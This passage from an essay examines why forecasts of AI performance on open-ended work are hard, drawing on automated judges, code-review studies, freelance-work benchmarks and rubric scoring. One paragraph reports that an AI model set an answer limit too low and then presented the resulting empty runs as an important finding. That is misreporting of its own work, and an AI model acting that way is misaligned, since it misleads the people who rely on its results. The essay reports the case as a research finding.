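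A different problem with scores based on expert solutions is that they can penalise a model for choosing another good approach. Suppose a task has two equally good approaches and the expert took one. Two models carry out either approach well, but one chooses the expert's approach 90% of the time and the other 10%. At the token where the approaches separate, their losses are 0.11 and 2.30. In a solution of 1,000 equally weighted tokens, this changes the average by only 0.002. The difference grows if the forecaster gives more weight to uncertain tokens. That weighting would help with solutions that are easy to follow but hard to find, but on an open-ended task it also increases the penalty for making different choices from the expert.

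Patel and colleagues suggest that experts working with AI could write solutions for fields such as drug discovery, where models aren't yet competent, but they tested their method only on tasks with checkable answers.

For proxy tasks, noise in the target scores makes a good proxy look worse than it is:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √reliability

Reliability is the correlation between two independent gradings of the same models. If it is 0.5, a proxy whose true correlation with task performance is 0.8 will have a measured correlation of 0.57. Adding graders reduces the noise but not any bias they share. If they all favour long answers, the forecaster will choose proxies that correlate with answer length.

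Most of these problems are inferences from how the methods work. The studies mainly covered multiple-choice questions, short answers and programs. The finding that tempting wrong choices make accuracy hard to predict comes from multiple choice alone. It is therefore still unknown whether forecasts would fail on research plans. Researchers have shown directly that automatic scores and expert judgements of the same work can differ widely. But these comparisons use existing models, so they test the score a forecast would predict, not the forecast itself.

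### When a model decides what passes

Hu and colleagues suggested, but didn't test, having GPT-4 judge whether a model's answer is better than its own. This conflicts with their rule against tasks where guessing can succeed, because GPT-4 will sometimes mistakenly prefer a poor answer. The success rate also depends on how good GPT-4's own answers are, so a model exactly as good as GPT-4 should win about half the time, whether those answers are excellent or useless.

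As with faulty unit tests, a judge's mistakes can outnumber a weak model's real successes. Suppose a judge passes every good answer and 1% of bad ones, and a small model's true success rate is 0.1%. Of 10,000 answers, about 110 will pass, but only 10 of those will be good.

One might expect such a generous judge to make forecasts too high, but it can make them too low. Suppose the model's true success rate rises to 1% when it grows tenfold, and follows the task scaling law exactly:

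| Model size | True success rate | Rate according to the judge | Forecast from the judge's first two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.1% | 1.1% | – |
| 10× | 1% | 2.0% | – |
| 100× | 4.6% | 5.6% | 3.3% |
| 1,000× | 13% | 14% | 5.2% |

The mistaken passes multiply the smallest model's pass rate by 11 and the next smallest's by only 2, so ability seems to grow more slowly than it does. If the ability is dangerous, underestimating its growth is worse than overestimating it.

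A forecaster who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

p = (q − f)/(1 − f − m)

Here q is the measured rate, f is the share of bad answers that the judge passes, and m is the share of good answers that it rejects. In the example, f = 1% and m = 0 give the true rate of 0.1%. But estimating f at 0.9% would double the result to 0.2%, and estimating it at 1.1% would reduce the result to zero. To measure f with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, experts would have to mark about 10,000 bad answers.

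Experts would have much less work if they checked only the answers that the judge passes. In the example, they would read 110 answers and find the 10 good ones. They would still miss any good answers that the judge rejected, and a count of 10 has a relative standard error of about a third.

A correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on every model's answers. The Remote Labor Index, or RLI, provides evidence against this. It consists of real freelance projects, such as floor plans, animations and web apps, and people decide whether an agent's work is at least as good as that of the professional who did the job. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace these people with an automated judge, an agent that opens both pieces of work and inspects them as a client would. The developers adjusted the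 judge's threshold until its overall pass rate on four older models matched the human one. They then applied it to two newer models:

| Models | Pass rate, human judges | Pass rate, automated judge | Share of bad work that the automated judge passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | about 3% | at most 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | at least 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | at least 11% |

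The last column follows from the other two. The automated judge was at least three times as likely to pass bad work by the newer models as by the older ones, so a correction measured on the older models would have failed on the newer ones.

One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but the 3D model it built was crude. A judge can catch this only by opening and inspecting the 3D file, and agents are still poor at operating 3D software.

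The judge ranked the models nearly correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, and the Center for AI Safety considers it useful for tracking relative progress. But forecasters also need to know the size of the improvement. From GPT-5.5 to Opus 4.8, the amount of acceptable work rose by a third according to people but only by a twentieth according to the judge.

An automated judge can agree with human experts most of the time and still be unreliable. If the experts accept only 3% of answers, a judge that rejects every answer agrees with them 97% of the time.

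### Code that passes its tests

In software, automatic and human scores can be compared directly on the same piece of work. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent's code passed the developers' tests, which it couldn't see, 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's researchers reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and found none that a project could accept without further work.

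Four of those 15 had passed the tests, but none was acceptable as submitted. All four included too few tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't do its main job correctly. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, about a third of the time the original work took. Zero out of four is compatible with a true acceptance rate as high as 53%, so the study shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

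METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) gives a much better estimate. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 code changes by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this inconsistency, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. The adjusted rates were still 24 percentage points below the test scores on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

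METR doesn't interpret this as a fundamental limit on the models. Each agent had one attempt, while a developer would normally revise the code after a reviewer's comments, and better instructions might fix many of the style problems. However, METR also asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write tests for one particular change, and these can reject other valid solutions. When METR had maintainers review changes that failed the tests, they found a wrongly rejected solution for one of 27 issues, so this error was much rarer in that sample.

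Even if the gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance stays steady, a forecast depends on whether "steady" means a constant difference or a constant ratio. METR's counts imply an average test score of about 56% and an adjusted acceptance rate of about 32%. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that a later model will pass 90% of the tests. Maintainers would accept 66% of its changes if the difference stays at 24 points, but only 51% if the ratio stays the same.

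### Paid work

According to Epoch AI's benchmark summary, *Remote Labor Index*, RLI's 240 projects come from 23 freelance fields and represent over 6,000 hours of professional work. When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably. Claude Fable 5 later completed 15.8%, or 38 projects. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates that result to July 2026 and gives it as 16.1%, a difference of less than one project.

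Part of the rise came from better tools. RLI gave the newer models stronger agent software and added a second agent that criticised the work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. RLI also allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for most models, because Fable 5 costs more to run.

Two scores are too few to choose a curve. Between the launch and July 2026, the best score rose by 13 points in about nine months. These are the forecasts for another nine months later, in April 2027:

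| Assumption | Forecast |
|---|---|
| The same rise in points | 29% |
| The same rise along an S-shaped curve | 58% |
| The same multiplication | 100% |

METR's method of ranking tasks by how long they take people doesn't help forecast performance on RLI, where success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took human professionals longer. Models still fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing a piece of music, but finish in minutes some jobs that take people a long time.

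In OpenAI's GDPval, experts also compare a model's work with a professional's, using tasks from 44 occupations. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it reported that the model matched or beat the professional on 71% of GDPval tasks. The same model scored 2.5% on RLI. The two benchmarks use nearly the same standard of quality, so most of the difference probably comes from the kinds of work they include. A forecast that AI will match professionals on 70% of tasks therefore means little unless it specifies the tasks.

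Even these benchmarks leave out much of an ordinary job. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and expect AI to become more useful in practice as its scores on them rise. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores wouldn't mean that AI can do the whole job.

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used rubrics that listed the separate requirements a human employee's work would have to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best and met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task.

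Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on those that involved judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A grader using a checklist might well give credit for running the experiment and writing up a result, even though the result would mislead anyone who relied on it.

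### Benchmark scores and practical help

High scores on a knowledge test don't guarantee that a model can help someone do the work. Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% of questions correctly on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists scored 22.1% on questions from their own specialities.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Four of the participants who could use AI models (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of those who had only the internet (6.6%). The difference wasn't statistically significant. A rough 95% interval for the effect of AI help runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, so a very large benefit from mid-2025 models is unlikely, but they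 could still nearly double the completion rate.

The trial covers steps that a written test leaves out. A novice has to notice a problem, describe it to the model, judge the reply and carry out the advice by hand. A forecaster could predict a future model's benchmark score exactly and still not know how much the model would help with these steps. Laboratory work isn't strictly open-ended, though, since biologists can test whether an experiment worked.

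### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

On open-ended tasks, people have to read all the attempts to find a good one, so extra attempts help less and the success rate of a single attempt matters more. Suppose a model succeeds 70% of the time, independently on each attempt. Its pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, is 99.8%, so a forecast of that metric would make the model look almost perfect. The chance that all five attempts succeed is only 17%.

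*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 86% when a model had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of the question. Problems with visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

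A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each try, would get five tries in a row right 86% of the time. But real errors probably cluster on certain questions, so a forecaster can't work out from the single-try score how often the model will get all five right. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks show how good a model can be but obscure how bad it can be. Consistency was easy to measure in their work because the questions have definite answers. On open-ended tasks, inconsistent grading would add to the variation in the model's scores.

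### Is the gap growing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations.

Reinforcement learning could plausibly explain such a gap. It has produced large gains in programming and maths, where a program can check each attempt, but it is harder to use when success is vague or slow to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, gives two results that fit this explanation. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring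 philosophical arguments.

These results show that models are weaker at judgement, but not that the gap is growing. The best evidence on the trend, METR's comparison of tests with maintainers' decisions, is weak. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates (standard error 5.5). For models that were the best at their release, the difference was 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). In one of the three projects, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

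A gap in percentage points can also grow when open-ended ability is simply a fixed distance behind. Suppose both scores follow the same S-shaped curve, σ(z) for checkable work and σ(z − 2) for open-ended work, where z is general ability:

| General ability, z | Checkable work | Open-ended work | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2% | 10 |
| 0 | 50% | 12% | 38 |
| 2 | 88% | 50% | 38 |
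| 4 | 98% | 88% | 10 |

The gap in scores grows between the first two rows and has almost closed by the last, although the lag is the same in every row. Anyone who claims that the gap is growing should therefore say which scale they used.

The opposing view is that general ability drives both kinds of performance, so open-ended work will improve along with everything else. RLI scores rose about sixfold in nine months, even with no automatic check on the quality of the work. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra shared first place on both the Epoch Capabilities Index and Epoch's own tasks. METR's 2025 study also raises the possibility that skills such as documentation are improving as quickly as the ability to pass tests, but from a lower level.

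This is reasonable evidence that general ability helps predict which model will be better at open-ended work, but general ability is much less useful for predicting when the work will be good enough. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch's tasks and found that none of them, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard for employees. The index is also built mainly from tests with checkable answers, so a general factor that explains those tests well may leave out some of what people value in open-ended work.

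### Scores that might work better

Rubrics turn one opinion about a whole piece of work into many smaller judgements, which gives weak models a chance to score above zero. The difficulty is getting from the rubric score to acceptance. Suppose a client accepts a piece of work only if it meets all 20 requirements, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 20 |
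|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 97% | 54% |
| 99% | 82% |

This works like exact-match scoring, with requirements in place of tokens. The table is consistent with Epoch's results, in which the best models met 65% of the requirements but none of the work was acceptable. It also suggests that rubric scores could rise steadily for a long time before the acceptance rate rises quickly. But requirements aren't independent, and Hong and colleagues warn that models may be meeting the easier ones. A forecaster would need a separate trend for each requirement, or at least for each of the hard ones.

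The set of tasks also has to stay fixed. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. That is sensible for a test of what AI still can't do, but removing tasks as models master them would make progress look slower than it is.

RLI and GDPval both use paired judgements, in which experts compare a model's work with a professional's. These judgements come closer to measuring what a client cares about. Their main weakness is that they don't separate models with similar performance well. On RLI, Opus 4.8 did 20 of 240 projects acceptably and GPT-5.5 did 15, a difference no larger than its standard error.

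Experts could also give partial credit. METR asked maintainers how close each code change was to being acceptable, and counted 80% of the way as a pass. This more lenient standard barely changed the estimated trend, and the models' scores were still only about half as high as their test scores. METR didn't use the partial grades to forecast a later model's performance.

Forecasters can also predict human preference ratings such as Elo, which turn into win rates with the formula

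P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A model rated 400 points above another should win 91% of the time. Ratings avoid the floor that makes weak models look alike, because even two bad answers can differ enough for people to prefer one. Pimpale and colleagues extrapolated Elo ratings by release date, but only as a step towards scores on checkable benchmarks. Their errors don't show how well anyone can forecast the preferences themselves.

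A higher rating doesn't mean that the work is good enough, since a model can beat its predecessor 91% of the time even if clients would reject the work of both. One solution is to rate the professionals' work on the same scale. If acceptable work counts as a win, the best agent on RLI was about 640 points below the professionals in October 2025 and 290 points below them in July 2026. Another gain of the same size would put the best agent slightly ahead by April 2027, with a success rate of 58%. This forecast is equivalent to the S-shaped one in the earlier table, so forecasting from ratings assumes that curve. Later RLI results can test the assumption, but only if the agents' tools and budgets stay the same.
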